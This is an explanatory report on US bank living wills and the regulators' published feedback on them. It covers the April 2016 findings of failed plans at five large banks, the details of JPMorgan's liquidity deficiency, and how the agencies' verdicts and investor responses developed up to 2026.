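In *Living wills and cross-border resolution of systemically important banks* (2013), the economists Jacopo Carmassi and Richard Herring examined the collapse of Lehman and then asked whether the public sections of living wills help investors discipline banks and help authorities resolve them. They believed they were the first to analyse these sections in depth. They concluded that the authorities were "a very long way from abolishing too-big-to-fail".

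The evidence for this conclusion was thin. Carmassi and Herring acknowledged that their data set was very small and that their observations needed checking against other public sources. They found the authorities "remarkably vague" about why parts of the plans were public, so they had to assume a purpose before judging whether the documents served it. The banks may also have prepared better than the public sections showed, because the confidential sections would have held the details. The Systemic Risk Council, a group that pressed for financial reform, supported the project.

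In December 2014 Carmassi and Herring presented further work to an FDIC advisory committee. Their slides, *Corporate Complexity & the Orderly Resolution of G-SIBs* (2014), argued that complex and opaque links within and between these banks had hindered supervisors before the financial crisis and made failures harder to manage afterwards. The agencies' instructions for 2015 asked banks to publish some information about such links, though only in general terms.

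The Office of Financial Research (OFR), a part of the US Treasury that studies financial risks, examined the living wills of the eight American G-SIBs. Six of the eight described single-point-of-entry strategies in 2015, according to OFR (2016). The banks had done little to streamline their core businesses since 2013, and the public sections gave "only a rough idea" of how they would manage their complexity in a failure. OFR also compared the corporate structures in the living wills with a Federal Reserve database, which listed many more legal entities for each bank. Some of this gap is expected, because a living will has to name only the subsidiaries the bank considers material. A researcher who used only the public sections would still greatly underestimate how many legal entities each bank has.

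Even the number of material entities is hard to establish. The trade publication Risk.net counted 166 in the eight G-SIBs' 2019 plans, down from 170 in 2017, in *‘Living wills’ show some G-Sibs will be simpler to resolve*, but 169 for the same banks and year in *To be resolved*. Such differences can arise when one count includes branches and another doesn't. JPMorgan's latest list, for example, has 19 material entities with branches and 13 without.

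Changes over time are also difficult to interpret. JPMorgan listed 24 material entities in 2019 and 19 in 2025, but this decline does not necessarily mean the bank became simpler. The bank reviews the list every year using its own criteria, and a company can drop off it by merging into another that takes over all its business, which leaves the group with just as much to wind down. To find out whether the bank had become simpler, a researcher would need the confidential mapping of businesses to subsidiaries.

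## Why did regulators publish their findings in April 2016, and what did they say?

In the first three rounds of living wills, from 2012 to 2014, outsiders could read the public section of each bank's plan but not the agencies' feedback on it. The agencies treated their feedback letters as confidential supervisory information, like the findings of a bank examination. A bank could not publish its letter or discuss it with other banks. On 13 April 2016 the agencies released their letters to eight of the largest American banks and announced that five of the eight plans had failed.

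### The confidential reviews of 2012 to 2014

Eleven banks, seven American and four foreign, filed the first plans in July 2012. The agencies found large gaps in them. In April 2013 they published guidance telling the banks to deal with five obstacles to an orderly failure: competing insolvency proceedings, foreign authorities that might not cooperate, services that might stop when one part of the group failed, trading partners that might cancel contracts, and a shortage of cash. The guidance applied to all eleven banks, so readers could not tell from it which bank had which problem.

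The banks filed again in October 2013. In August 2014, the agencies sent each bank a confidential letter and announced the failings that many of the plans shared. In a later history of the process, the Federal Reserve and FDIC wrote that the banks had made unrealistic or poorly supported assumptions about how customers, investors, clearing houses and regulators would behave. The banks had also not made the changes to their structure and practices that would improve the chances of an orderly failure, and in some cases had not identified them.

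The agencies agreed on these failings, but only the FDIC's board found that all eleven plans were not credible and would not facilitate an orderly resolution. The Federal Reserve's board told the banks to take meaningful action, and noted that the agencies had said in 2011 that they expected the first plans to be a foundation for better ones. Without the Federal Reserve's agreement, the FDIC's finding set no deadline and could not lead to sanctions. The FDIC later rejected the 2014 plans of three more foreign banks, again without the Federal Reserve.

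The confidential feedback also came too late to be of much use. The eleven banks filed their 2014 plans about a month before they received the August letters on their 2013 plans. The agencies gave the 2014 plans only a short review, sent no written feedback on them, and told the banks to use the August letters to prepare their July 2015 plans. The agencies warned publicly that they expected to fail the 2015 plans if the banks had not improved them enough.

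### What the Government Accountability Office found

Jeb Hensarling, the chairman of the House Financial Services Committee, asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to examine how the agencies reviewed the plans. GAO's *Resolution Plans* (2016) came out on 12 April 2016, the day before the agencies' announcement. GAO's auditors read the agencies' internal guidance, review papers and board minutes, and interviewed 25 companies that filed plans and 20 outsiders, including bankruptcy lawyers, investors, academics and credit rating agencies. GAO cautioned that the company interviews could not be generalized to all filers.

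According to GAO, the two agencies reviewed each plan separately but in similar ways. For a large bank, each agency assigned a team of five or six people, who first checked that the plan contained everything the rule required. The team then spent about two months reviewing that bank individually, and the agencies spent another two months or so comparing selected issues across banks. Senior staff reviewed the findings before the two boards voted. On average, banks waited about nine months for feedback after filing a plan.

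GAO's main criticism was that nobody outside the agencies knew how they used these findings to judge a plan. The FDIC had a written framework for deciding whether a plan was deficient, but regarded it as confidential supervisory information. FDIC officials summarised the framework as three questions: whether the plan would work, whether the bank could carry it out, and whether the bank had made resolution planning part of its governance. The Federal Reserve was still writing its own framework and used the FDIC's in discussions between the agencies.

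Nearly all of the eight large filers that GAO interviewed on this point thought "credible" was a subjective standard that the agencies had not clearly defined. One company complained that banks could waste time and money working towards an unclear goal. Officials replied that they had to use judgment, because the same weakness could matter much more at one bank than at another. This reasonably justifies a flexible standard, but it does not explain why the agencies had to keep their questions secret. GAO pointed out that both agencies already published their bank examination manuals, and recommended that they disclose at least parts of the frameworks.

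GAO also asked whether anyone used the public sections. Nearly all of the nine academics and rating agencies it interviewed said the sections from 2012 to 2014 were uninformative. Most of the filers had received few or no comments from shareholders or creditors. GAO read transcripts of investor conferences held by five large filers between August 2014 and June 2015 and found only three analysts who asked about the plans. Most of the outsiders who commented on the earlier sections thought the 2015 ones were better. One large bank published a longer section in 2015 and prepared for more questions, but received no more than before.

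Investors may have ignored the public sections because the sections contained little of value, or because the subject did not interest them. We cannot tell which from GAO's interviews. The eleven first-wave banks generally said in their 2015 public sections that their plans would work without taxpayers' help, so these assessments would have given investors little cause for alarm.

Most of the larger filers and outsiders GAO interviewed said that planning had made banks better prepared for an orderly failure or could reduce the risk to the financial system. But around half did not expect a bank to be able to follow its written plan in a real failure, because the circumstances would differ from those in the plan. The larger filers estimated that a plan cost between about $500,000 and $105 million, although the lowest estimate covered only outside advisers and the highest included staff and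 projects to improve the bank's systems.

GAO recommended that the agencies publish information about their frameworks, publish some of the criteria by which they let smaller banks file reduced plans, and give banks more time between feedback and the next plan. The agencies agreed with all three recommendations and wrote that they were committed to more public disclosure. GAO's tracking page lists all three as implemented. On 13 April, the agencies published a framework and lengthened the largest banks' filing schedule. In June they published the criteria for reduced plans, which covered foreign banks with limited U.S. operations and less than $50 billion in U.S. assets.

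### Why the agencies released the letters

GAO did not recommend publishing the feedback letters. The law did not require it either, since the agencies have to notify only the bank of its deficiencies.

The Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Agencies announce determinations and provide feedback on resolution plans* (2016) stated only that the Federal Reserve "is releasing" the letters. It cited no law that required or authorised the release, so the agencies seem to have published the letters by choice. They probably had more freedom to release their own judgments than to release the banks' plans, because the Act's confidentiality requirement concerns information that banks submit. The redactions in JPMorgan's letter are consistent with this, since much of the missing text appears to be detail from the bank's plan.

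The agencies did not explain in the announcement why they chose to publish, so their reasons must partly be inferred. GAO's criticism is a good explanation for the framework but a weaker one for the letters, although it added to the pressure for openness. Federal Reserve officials had told GAO that they were considering whether to release more information but had no date for a decision. Two academics told GAO that the public was being asked to put too much trust in regulators who had failed in 2008.

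The severity of the decisions may have been another reason to publish. In earlier years the agencies had sent private advice, but now they had jointly rejected the plans of five very large banks, with a deadline for fixing them and possible sanctions. This would have been hard to keep secret for long, and announcing the rejections without the reasons would have left investors guessing what was wrong at each bank. In *Determinations and Feedback on Resolution Plans*, FDIC chairman Gruenberg (2016) called the agencies' actions "a significant step forward" in using their authority over living wills.

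Publication soon became normal. The Federal Reserve's web page *Agency Feedback Letters for 2016* (2016) also lists letters to two smaller American banks and follow-up letters to the five whose plans failed. The agencies were still publishing feedback letters in 2026. But if they publish by choice, they could stop without amending the joint rule.

### The assessment framework

The agencies released three things at 8 a.m. on 13 April: the eight letters, new guidance for the plans due in July 2017, and a document explaining how they had judged the 2015 plans. In that document, the Federal Reserve and FDIC named seven main elements of their review:

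- **Capital:** whether the bank had enough capital to support every subsidiary its strategy needed, and whether it took that amount into account when deciding when to file for bankruptcy.
- **Liquidity:** whether it could forecast how much cash it would need in a failure and in which parts of the group.
- **Governance mechanisms:** whether it had triggers that would alert its directors to trouble early enough to act.
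- **Operational capabilities:** whether it could track collateral, produce financial data for each subsidiary, stay connected to payment systems, and keep shared services such as computer systems running.
- **Legal entity rationalization:** whether it had simplified its structure of subsidiaries and prepared parts of the business for sale or closure.
- **Derivatives and trading activities:** whether it had properly analysed how it would shrink or wind down its trading.
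- **Responsiveness:** whether it had acted on the agencies' earlier feedback.

The agencies judged the banks partly against 2014 letters that the public had not seen. They wrote that a bank's lack of progress on a problem raised in its letter could itself be grounds for finding a deficiency. An outsider reading the 2016 findings could therefore learn that a bank had made too little progress, but could not compare its work with what the agencies had requested.

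The framework also has no scores, weights or pass marks, so banks could see which subjects to work on but could not predict the agencies' verdict. For example, the agencies classed underdeveloped governance triggers as a deficiency at Bank of America and JPMorgan, but did not class the weaknesses they found in Citigroup's triggers as one. They partly explained the decision on JPMorgan, whose strategy depended on filing for bankruptcy in time, but did not explain in their published summaries why Citigroup's weaknesses were less serious.

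### The deficiencies at five banks

The agencies found 16 deficiencies in the plans of Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, JPMorgan Chase, State Street and Wells Fargo. The banks had until 1 October 2016 to respond. The table is based on the summaries the agencies published with the framework.

| Bank | Subject | What was wrong | Required remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of America | Liquidity | Inadequate methods for keeping enough liquidity available to material entities and for estimating their needs in resolution | Put an acceptable model into use and improve the estimates of what each entity needs to keep operating |
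| Bank of America | Governance | Underdeveloped triggers for sending money to subsidiaries and filing for bankruptcy in time | Present a detailed project plan for governance mechanisms to support the recapitalisation and funding |
| Bank of New York Mellon | Operations | Too little progress in identifying shared services and arranging backups | Identify all critical services, match them to the businesses that use them, and analyse the risks of interruption |
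| Bank of New York Mellon | Operations | Doubtful assumptions and thin analysis behind its strategy of using a bridge bank, a temporary bank that takes over from a failed one | Resolve three specific concerns or propose another strategy |
| Bank of New York Mellon | Legal structure | Had not applied its criteria for a simpler structure to all material entities | Meet its own project deadlines and set up a process for applying the criteria in future |
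| JPMorgan Chase | Liquidity | Inadequate methods for keeping enough liquidity available to material entities and for estimating their needs in resolution | Put an appropriate model into use and improve the estimates of what each entity needs |
| JPMorgan Chase | Legal structure | Inadequate criteria, and too few workable options for selling businesses | Set clear criteria, make it easier to recapitalise subsidiaries, and analyse the obstacles and possible buyers for each sale |
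| JPMorgan Chase | Derivatives | Too little support for its strategy of shrinking its trading, and no fallback | Plan how to keep or regain good credit ratings, and estimate the cost of an orderly wind-down without them |
| JPMorgan Chase | Governance | Underdeveloped triggers, although the strategy depends on a timely bankruptcy filing | Amend the directors' instructions, or plan to, so that triggers lead to specific actions and reflect forecasts of liquidity and capital |
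| State Street | Operations | Too little progress in identifying shared services and arranging backups | Identify all critical services and match them to the businesses that use them |
| State Street | Legal structure | Underdeveloped criteria for a simpler structure | Set clear criteria that also make it easier to recapitalise subsidiaries |
| State Street | Capital | Doubtful assumptions about the capital its strategy needs | Revise the forecast so that capital meets or exceeds the regulatory standard for a "well-capitalized" bank |
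| State Street | Liquidity | Inadequate analysis of the liquidity that material entities would need | Improve the estimates, including what it needs to keep providing payment and settlement services |
| Wells Fargo | Governance | Material errors in the plan | Put a reliable process in place for checking the plan's accuracy and consistency |
| Wells Fargo | Operations | Too little progress on shared services and on the capabilities needed to sell businesses and regional units | Identify all critical services and match them to businesses and regional units |
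| Wells Fargo | Legal structure | Underdeveloped criteria for a simpler structure | Set clear criteria and show in detail that it could separate each regional unit |

The agencies cautioned that how much a bank had to fix depended on the nature of its deficiencies, not their number, so ranking the five banks by number of deficiencies would mean little. Bank of America could meet one of its two requirements with a project plan, while JPMorgan had to develop and introduce a new liquidity model. Wells Fargo was the only one of the five without additional shortcomings, but the agencies thought the errors in its plan undermined confidence in its preparations.

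The official wording makes comparison even harder. For all five banks, the agencies used the statutory phrase "is not credible or would not facilitate an orderly resolution", without saying which fault applied. Cleary Gottlieb's *Federal Reserve and FDIC Find Resolution Plans of Five U.S. Financial Institutions* (2016), a law firm note published the same day as the findings, shortened this to "not credible". The shorter phrase suggests that the agencies disbelieved the plans, but under the full wording they could have found the plans believable and still inadequate.

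The agencies also published improvements the banks had made. All eight had signed an industry agreement to delay the cancellation of derivatives contracts when a bank fails. Such cancellations were one of the main problems at Lehman. Many had also changed their contracts with important suppliers so that services would continue as long as the bank met its obligations. American Banker's bank-by-bank summary of the results listed improvements at Wells Fargo, including more high-quality assets and fewer subsidiaries. Wells Fargo said it was "disappointed" but called the feedback "constructive and valuable".

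### Split verdicts on Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley

The agencies disagreed about two of the eight plans. The FDIC found that Goldman Sachs's plan failed the statutory test and identified deficiencies in it, but the Federal Reserve did not join the finding. In their joint summary, the agencies mentioned weaknesses in how the bank planned for derivatives and estimated its liquidity needs after a bankruptcy filing. Only the Federal Reserve found that Morgan Stanley's plan failed the test, and it identified one deficiency. The plan's main weakness was the bank's liquidity position for resolution.

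A weakness is a deficiency only if both agencies agree that it is, so all of these weaknesses officially counted as shortcomings. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley had until July 2017 to address them, nine months longer than the five banks that had failed. If one agency's vote had been enough, seven of the eight plans would have failed. Only Citigroup's plan passed with both agencies, though it still had shortcomings. The FDIC had rejected Citigroup's 2013 plan along with the other ten.

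The requirement that both agencies agree also favours a bank after they have found a deficiency in its plan. According to the framework document, either agency alone can find that the bank has fixed the deficiency.

Publishing the split verdicts let readers see that a plan with no official deficiencies had still failed in one regulator's judgment. The verdicts also suggest that the FDIC was not simply the stricter agency, despite its lone vote in 2014. But the agencies did not publish the arguments on each side, so an investor in Goldman Sachs could not tell why the FDIC was more worried than the Federal Reserve.

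The Federal Reserve reissued its published letter to Morgan Stanley because a drafting error had labelled a weakness as a deficiency instead of a shortcoming. The agencies said the correction did not affect the bank or what it had to do. Still, the two labels have very different legal consequences, and if the letter had been confidential, only the bank and its supervisors would have noticed the mistake.

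### What the letter revealed about JPMorgan's liquidity

In July 2015 the largest banks had to say only in general terms, in their public sections, where each material entity's liquidity came from. That year JPMorgan also published a summary of the separate plans for its two insured banks. The contents list of that summary, JPMorgan Chase (2015), includes headings for sources of funds and for high-quality liquid assets.

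Figures on those subjects help a reader judge how much liquidity a bank has, but the agencies were mainly concerned with where JPMorgan kept its liquidity and whether the money could move in a crisis. The Federal Reserve and FDIC (2016) wrote in their 12 April letter to the bank that its plan relied on moving large amounts of liquidity around the group under stress. Under the plan, the parent company would send money to subsidiaries, including its American securities firms, just before filing for bankruptcy.

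The parent had deposited some of that money at a foreign branch and planned to withdraw it, but the local authorities might stop the branch from sending it home, a practice called ring-fencing. The branch could also need the cash itself, because outside customers might withdraw money, another part of the group lent it large sums overnight, and a third part relied on it for funding. If the cash did not come back in time, the parent might be unable to support the subsidiaries that its strategy was meant to keep open.

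A total for the whole group, however large, could not have revealed this problem. The agencies therefore told JPMorgan to measure each material entity on its own. For each one, the bank had to subtract expected net outflows from high-quality liquid assets over at least 30 days of stress. It then had to hold enough liquidity to cover the sum of all the shortfalls:

*liquidity needed = sum, over all material entities, of the larger of zero and (net outflows − liquid assets)*

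Suppose a group has three subsidiaries. One has $30 billion more than it needs, and the other two are short by $10 billion and $15 billion. The group as a whole has $5 billion to spare, but under the agencies' method it needs $25 billion ready for the two subsidiaries that are short. It cannot count the $30 billion surplus, because that money might be trapped in the first subsidiary. The bank also had to treat loans between its subsidiaries like loans from outsiders, and assume an overnight loan would not be renewed.

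The agencies asked JPMorgan to solve this by balancing liquidity placed in its subsidiaries in advance with reserves held at the parent. Money held in a subsidiary is available when that subsidiary needs it, but the parent can send its own reserves wherever an unexpected outflow occurs.

They also found that the bank had not properly estimated how much cash its subsidiaries would need after the parent went bankrupt. Its plan gave daily cash flows for only the first seven and last four days of the stress period before the bankruptcy filing, and the first three days after it. The bank had to estimate the minimum cash each entity needed to operate and each entity's peak funding needs until it was stable again. It also had to use these estimates to tell its directors when the parent might have to file.

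The agencies criticised JPMorgan's models, its forecasts and the location of its liquidity, and they credited it with relying less on short-term borrowing. These criticisms don't mean that JPMorgan was short of cash in 2016, but readers of the letter could see a specific way in which its plan might fail. A month earlier, the advocacy coalition Americans for Financial Reform (2016) had asked the agencies whether banks would have access to enough liquidity in bankruptcy. In the letter, the agencies gave a partial answer for JPMorgan, finding that the bank had not shown that it would.

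The agencies also required JPMorgan's October 2016 submission to include a public section explaining what the bank had done about the deficiencies and, in general terms, what it planned to do about the shortcomings. The resulting document, JPMorgan Chase's *Resolution Plan Public Filing* (2016), has an appendix that summarises the agencies' letter. Readers could therefore compare the bank's answer with the criticism, which had been impossible in 2014 because the letters were confidential.

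### What the agencies left out

The published letter to JPMorgan has gaps in the middle of sentences. Readers can tell that the plan depended on getting cash back from one foreign branch, but not which branch or how much cash. The letter also omits the amount of money the parent planned to send to subsidiaries and the names of the parts of the group that lent to the branch or borrowed from it.

The agencies had good reason to withhold the branch's name. They had just described it as exposed to large outflows under stress, and its lenders might have withdrawn their money if they had recognised it. The case for withholding the amounts is less clear. A rough range would have helped readers judge how serious the problem was, but it might also have helped them identify the branch.

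The agencies also removed the list of businesses that JPMorgan might sell in a crisis. Publishing it could have alarmed those businesses' clients and staff, but the need for secrecy may not have lasted, since by 2025 JPMorgan's own public section named some of the businesses it might sell. It is less clear why the agencies withheld the wording of an internal criterion that they had criticised for ignoring complexity. Readers cannot check that criticism without the wording.

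The agencies left other details in the letter. They explained that JPMorgan's main bank owned its British securities firm through several layers of holding companies, with different funding arrangements between them, and that this could delay an attempt to rebuild the firm's capital. The parent could provide the capital directly, but might then run into legal limits on dealings between a bank and related companies. The joint rule lets banks keep this kind of information about links between subsidiaries in the confidential section, but the agencies published it.

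## What happened after the findings became public?

The five banks whose plans had failed had until 1 October 2016 to submit their remedies. The Federal Reserve (2016) and the FDIC told Wells Fargo in their April letter that the submission would also count as its annual plan for 2016, so the bank only had to include its answer to the letter. Like JPMorgan, Wells Fargo also had to explain its remedies in a separate public section. The agencies reviewed only the deficiencies that autumn and left the banks' shortcomings for the next full plans, due in July 2017.

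### Wells Fargo fails a second time

On 13 December 2016 the boards of both agencies unanimously found that Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, JPMorgan Chase and State Street had fixed all their deficiencies, and that Wells Fargo, the fifth bank, had fixed one of its three (Federal Reserve, *Agencies announce determinations on October resolution plan submissions*, 2016). Wells Fargo had fixed the governance problem behind the errors in its plan, but not the problems with its legal structure or the services its subsidiaries share.

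American Banker's *Wells Flunks Second Living Wills Test; Growth Restricted* summarised the agencies' view that much of Wells Fargo's response on its legal structure amounted to "a few sentences of aspirational guidance".

The agencies then set out a series of penalties:

1. With immediate effect, Wells Fargo could not establish international bank entities or acquire any nonbank subsidiary.
2. The bank had to submit another revision by 31 March 2017. If that failed too, the agencies would cap its nonbank and broker-dealer assets at their level of 30 September 2016.
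3. If the deficiencies remained after two years, the agencies could order the bank to sell assets or operations.

Only the first penalty took effect, and it was fairly mild. Wells Fargo could keep its existing foreign and nonbank businesses, and the ban did not affect its ordinary domestic banking. The agencies lifted the restrictions on 24 April 2017, a little over four months later. They had accepted the March revision, again unanimously, and they published a letter about the steps the bank had taken, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies announce Wells Fargo has remediated resolution plan deficiencies* (2017).

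No bank other than Wells Fargo seems to have faced sanctions over its living will. GAO, which returned to the subject in July 2025, read the agencies' letters on plans filed from 2015 to 2023 and found only two deficiencies that a bank had not fixed by the deadline, the same number as at Wells Fargo.

### The verdicts from 2017 to 2026

| Plans filed | Findings published | Banks | Deficiencies | Shortcomings |
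|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | December 2017 | Eight American G-SIBs | None | Bank of America, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Wells Fargo |
| 2018 | December 2018 | Four foreign banks | None | Barclays, Credit Suisse, Deutsche Bank, UBS |
| 2019 | December 2019 | Eight American G-SIBs | None | Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, State Street, Wells Fargo |
| 2021 | November 2022 | Eight American G-SIBs | None | Citigroup |
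| 2021, for the two banks with findings | December 2022 | 71 other domestic and foreign banks | Two, both at Credit Suisse | BNP Paribas |
| 2023 | June 2024 | Eight American G-SIBs | None | Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase |
| July 2025 | May 2026 | Eight American G-SIBs and 56 foreign banks | None | None |
| October 2025 | September 2026 | 15 domestic and foreign banks | None | None at American Express, despite serious criticism |

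Since 2016, the agencies have found new joint deficiencies at only one bank, Credit Suisse. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies announce results of resolution plan review* (2022), which covers 71 banks, describes two deficiencies in the plan for its American operations. The bank could not adequately forecast its cash flows in a failure, and its governance of the planning was weak. The plan lacked necessary information, and the agencies doubted that it had gone through "appropriate internal review and coordination", the trade publication Banking Dive reported. The agencies gave Credit Suisse until 31 May 2023 to fix the governance and until July 2024 to fix the forecasts, both well beyond the normal 90 days. The bank collapsed in March 2023, before either deadline.

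After 2016, every finding against the American G-SIBs was a shortcoming rather than a deficiency. The subject of the shortcomings changed over time. Citigroup's 2022 shortcoming concerned the quality and management of its data, according to ICBA's *Living will deficiencies at Citi as regulators push more stringent approach* (2022). ICBA, which represents small banks, wrongly used the word "deficiencies" in its headline.

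In 2024 the agencies doubted that four banks could plan how to wind down their derivatives trading in conditions other than the ones the banks had assumed. The FDIC considered the weakness at Citigroup a deficiency but the Federal Reserve did not, so it counted as a less serious shortcoming, as at the other three banks.

The 2024 letters also contained requests that the agencies did not label, so a count of shortcomings leaves them out. JPMorganChase reports in its 2025 public section that the agencies asked it to improve its programme for testing its own preparations, and to show that it could sort its derivatives by trading partner when modelling a wind-down.

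In May 2026 the agencies announced that all four banks had dealt with the derivatives problem. Bank of America, for example, had improved its "global wind-down tool" and could now run it for dates outside its normal production schedule, the agencies wrote, according to Banking Dive. They found no new problems at any of the eight G-SIBs or at the 56 foreign banks reviewed alongside them. In every previous cycle, they had identified shortcomings at at least some of the G-SIBs, according to the law firm commentary on Mondaq.

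### American Express and criticism without a label

*Fed & FDIC cite 'significant uncertainty' in Amex living will* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that the agencies found no deficiency at any of the 15 banks they judged in September 2026, but doubted whether American Express's plan was feasible. Gould, the Comptroller of the Currency, voted against the feedback letter to American Express, which he called "non-'shortcoming' feedback" (*OCC Comptroller Gould Votes Against Resolution Plan Feedback for American Express*, 2026).

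This seems inconsistent with the joint rule, since significant doubts about feasibility seem to fit its definition of a shortcoming. A rule that GAO describes may explain it. When the two boards disagree on whether a weakness is even a shortcoming, they describe it in the letter but do not count it as a formal finding. GAO found only one such case in the letters on plans from 2013 to 2023. Alternatively, the agencies may have agreed to keep the criticism informal because American Express is not systemically important.

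Gould objected that the letter was too harsh. In his view, the agencies told the bank to address significant concerns without detailing them or explaining what would happen if it did not, while keeping full discretion to act more severely next time. He argued that the changes most likely to protect the bank would be costly and unsuitable for it. If he is right, a criticism that isn't labelled a shortcoming can put as much pressure on a bank as a shortcoming would, while giving it less guidance on how to respond.

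### How reviewers grade a weakness

The agencies have never published a scale for separating deficiencies from shortcomings. GAO read internal papers on 27 plans that ten banks filed between 2017 and 2023 to find out how the agencies tell them apart. It chose banks with many weaknesses, so the sample is not typical of all filers.

GAO found that staff considered the nature of a weakness, its possible effect and how likely that effect was. Senior staff then made a recommendation to each board, and the boards decided. Officials told GAO, much as they had in 2016, that both staff and boards relied largely on professional judgment and the bank's circumstances.

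The agencies reviewed plans separately in the early rounds. They now usually review the American G-SIBs' plans together, and their staffs meet to settle differences before going to the boards. They still review other banks' plans separately and compare findings afterwards. Joint review probably reduces duplicated work and contradictory requests. It may also let staff resolve some disagreements, like those over Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, before they appear in a published letter. GAO counted seven cases in which the boards still disagreed about whether a weakness was a deficiency.

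### Why the number of findings fell

GAO counted 20 deficiencies in the plans filed from 2013 to 2023, 18 of them in the five failed 2015 plans. (The agencies' published summaries list 16, so GAO probably divided some of them differently.) It also found 151 shortcomings at American and foreign G-SIBs, 98% of all shortcomings. Of all the deficiencies and shortcomings, 86% were in plans filed from 2013 to 2015, and only about 24 were in plans filed over the next eight years.

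The early figures are less certain than the later ones because the agencies did not label individual weaknesses in their letters on the 2013 and 2014 plans, and GAO had to decide which criticisms to count as shortcomings. But the decline is so large that there would still be a drop even if GAO had miscounted a fair number of them.

The agencies' explanation is that the plans improved. Officials told GAO that the plans had "matured" as the banks and agencies learned what an orderly failure would involve, and that reviews had moved from fundamental issues to whether banks could carry out their strategies. If so, banks had fewer weaknesses even though the agencies were asking harder questions.

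There is decent evidence that the banks improved their plans, at least in the first years. The same two boards that failed four banks in April 2016 cleared them unanimously in December. Martin Gruenberg chaired the FDIC both when it rejected the 2015 plans and when the 2017 plans passed without a deficiency, so a change of political leadership cannot explain the steepest part of the fall in findings. GAO also found that banks generally fixed their weaknesses on time. In April 2025, only one shortcoming in a plan from 2015 or later was still open past its deadline, and the agencies had given that bank an extension.

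But the agencies decided both what was wrong and whether a bank had fixed it, and outsiders could not check the remedies against the full plans. Some of the improvement also had other causes. The agencies have found no weakness in the capital part of any plan since 2015. Federal Reserve officials partly credit a separate rule, issued in 2017, that requires the largest banks to hold enough long-term debt to absorb losses in a failure. A bank that complied with that rule would have solved much of the capital problem without improving its resolution plan.

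Other evidence suggests that the agencies softened their standard, or at least became more reluctant to use the formal labels. In December 2022 they reported no weakness at 69 of the 71 banks they reviewed. Yet GAO reports that they had found optimistic assumptions in some of the 2021 plans from the triennial full filers, the large foreign and mid-sized American banks. Some of these plans too readily assumed that the bank would have resources in bankruptcy or could get financial assistance. The agencies responded in 2024 with general guidance. This treats every bank alike and helps those that had not made the mistake, but readers cannot tell which banks had made it.

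BNP Paribas's 2021 plan had no realistic strategy for keeping its important American repurchase business (short-term lending against securities) going. The agencies had raised this problem in 2019, and the bank provided no information in the 2021 plan to correct it, according to *Statement of CFPB Director Rohit Chopra*. Chopra headed the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and sat on the FDIC's board. The agencies could have called the weakness a deficiency but settled on a shortcoming, the milder finding.

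By 2026 the agencies were also giving banks fewer instructions. Mondaq links this to deregulation under the second Trump administration and to staff shortages at the agencies. When the agencies closed the four derivatives shortcomings, they cited checks by the banks' own risk managers and internal auditors. This is reasonable if the auditors are independent and the agencies test their work, but the published verdict still depends partly on the banks' assessment of themselves. The agencies still do some checking. They reported that banks had carried out exercises, such as speeding up asset sales and drawing on backup liquidity, and they announced more tests of the banks' capabilities for 2027.

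A third change is that G-SIBs now alternate between full plans and targeted plans, which have a narrower scope. This may make the recent results look better than they otherwise would. The agencies found one shortcoming in the targeted plans of 2021, four in the full plans of 2023 and none in the targeted plans of 2025. Three rounds are too few to establish a pattern, but a clean result in a targeted review is weaker evidence of a sound plan than a clean result in a full one.

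Better plans probably explain most of the fall between 2015 and 2017. A softer standard and narrower plans probably explain more of the clean result in 2026 than better plans do, though this is less certain because so much depends on confidential material. The full plans due in 2027 should be a better test if the agencies still use "shortcoming" the same way.

### How investors responded

The shares of all eight banks rose on 13 April 2016, the day of the announcement. Fox reports in *Regulators intent on key plans* that Wells Fargo's closed 2.64% higher and the other seven gained more than 3%. These figures are not adjusted for how the rest of the market moved. JPMorgan also published its quarterly results that morning, which may have moved bank shares more than the findings on the living wills did.

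Comparing the eight banks with each other is a little more useful, because most of the same things affected all their share prices. If investors had cared much about the verdicts, the five banks whose plans failed should have done worse than the other three. Wells Fargo, one of the five, had the smallest gain, but the other four rose by more than 3%, as did Citigroup, which passed. The verdicts could still have had an effect of a few tenths of a percent, too small to see in these figures.

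The analysts whom Fox quotes expected the banks to fix their plans. Keefe, Bruyette & Woods, an investment bank that specialises in financial companies, thought all five would have remedies ready by October, and four did. It worried most about State Street and Bank of New York Mellon, whose lower expenses meant that extra regulatory costs would weigh more heavily, but both passed in December. It also thought the errors in Wells Fargo's plan put that bank at greater risk. Wells Fargo fixed the errors but not the plan's other problems.

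John Corston, a former FDIC official who was advising Deloitte, described the process more accurately. He said the banks could not solve some of the problems in five months but might satisfy the agencies with a plan for solving them. He too expected banks to act before the agencies imposed any penalty.

Investors may have been calm because they understood the letters and judged the problems solvable, or because they thought the agencies would never break up a bank, whatever the letters contained. The share prices fit both explanations. The market's response was also muted when the agencies closed the derivatives shortcomings in May 2026, according to the Miami Herald.

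Nicola Cetorelli and James Traina looked for a slower effect in *Resolving "Too Big to Fail"* (2018), a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. If investors expect the government to rescue a large bank, they accept a lower return for funding it. A credible living will should make a rescue less likely, and investors should then demand a higher return. Cetorelli and Traina used synthetic control, comparing banks that had to write living wills with weighted combinations of banks that did not. They chose the weights so that the two had similar funding costs before the rule.

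Cetorelli and Traina found that the living-will rule raised a bank's annual cost of capital by 22 basis points (0.22 percentage points), or about 10% of its total funding costs. For a bank with $1 trillion in funding, this would be $2.2 billion a year. Nearly all the increase came from the cost of equity. The cost of deposits did not change measurably, as one would expect if insured depositors feel safe with or without the rule. The researchers concluded that the rule had reduced the subsidy that large banks get from the expectation of a rescue.

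This is much better evidence than one day's share prices, but investors could have been reacting to more than the living wills. Banks that met the $50 billion threshold for writing them also faced other strict requirements under the same part of the Dodd-Frank Act. The study also cannot isolate the effect of disclosure, because every bank that had to write a plan also had to publish part of it.

### What publication itself changed

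A year after the agencies sent confidential letters in 2014, the banks' plans still had many of the same problems. After the 2016 letters were published, four of the five banks whose plans had failed satisfied the agencies with their October submissions. Publication may have helped, but this comparison alone doesn't prove that it did.

The effect of publication is hard to isolate because the agencies changed several things at once. The banks had faced no deadline or sanctions in 2014, but in 2016 they had less than six months to avoid possible restrictions on their business. The 2016 letters also specified remedies, which made it easier for banks to comply. A fair test of publication would need some banks to receive the same findings and deadlines in confidence, and none did.

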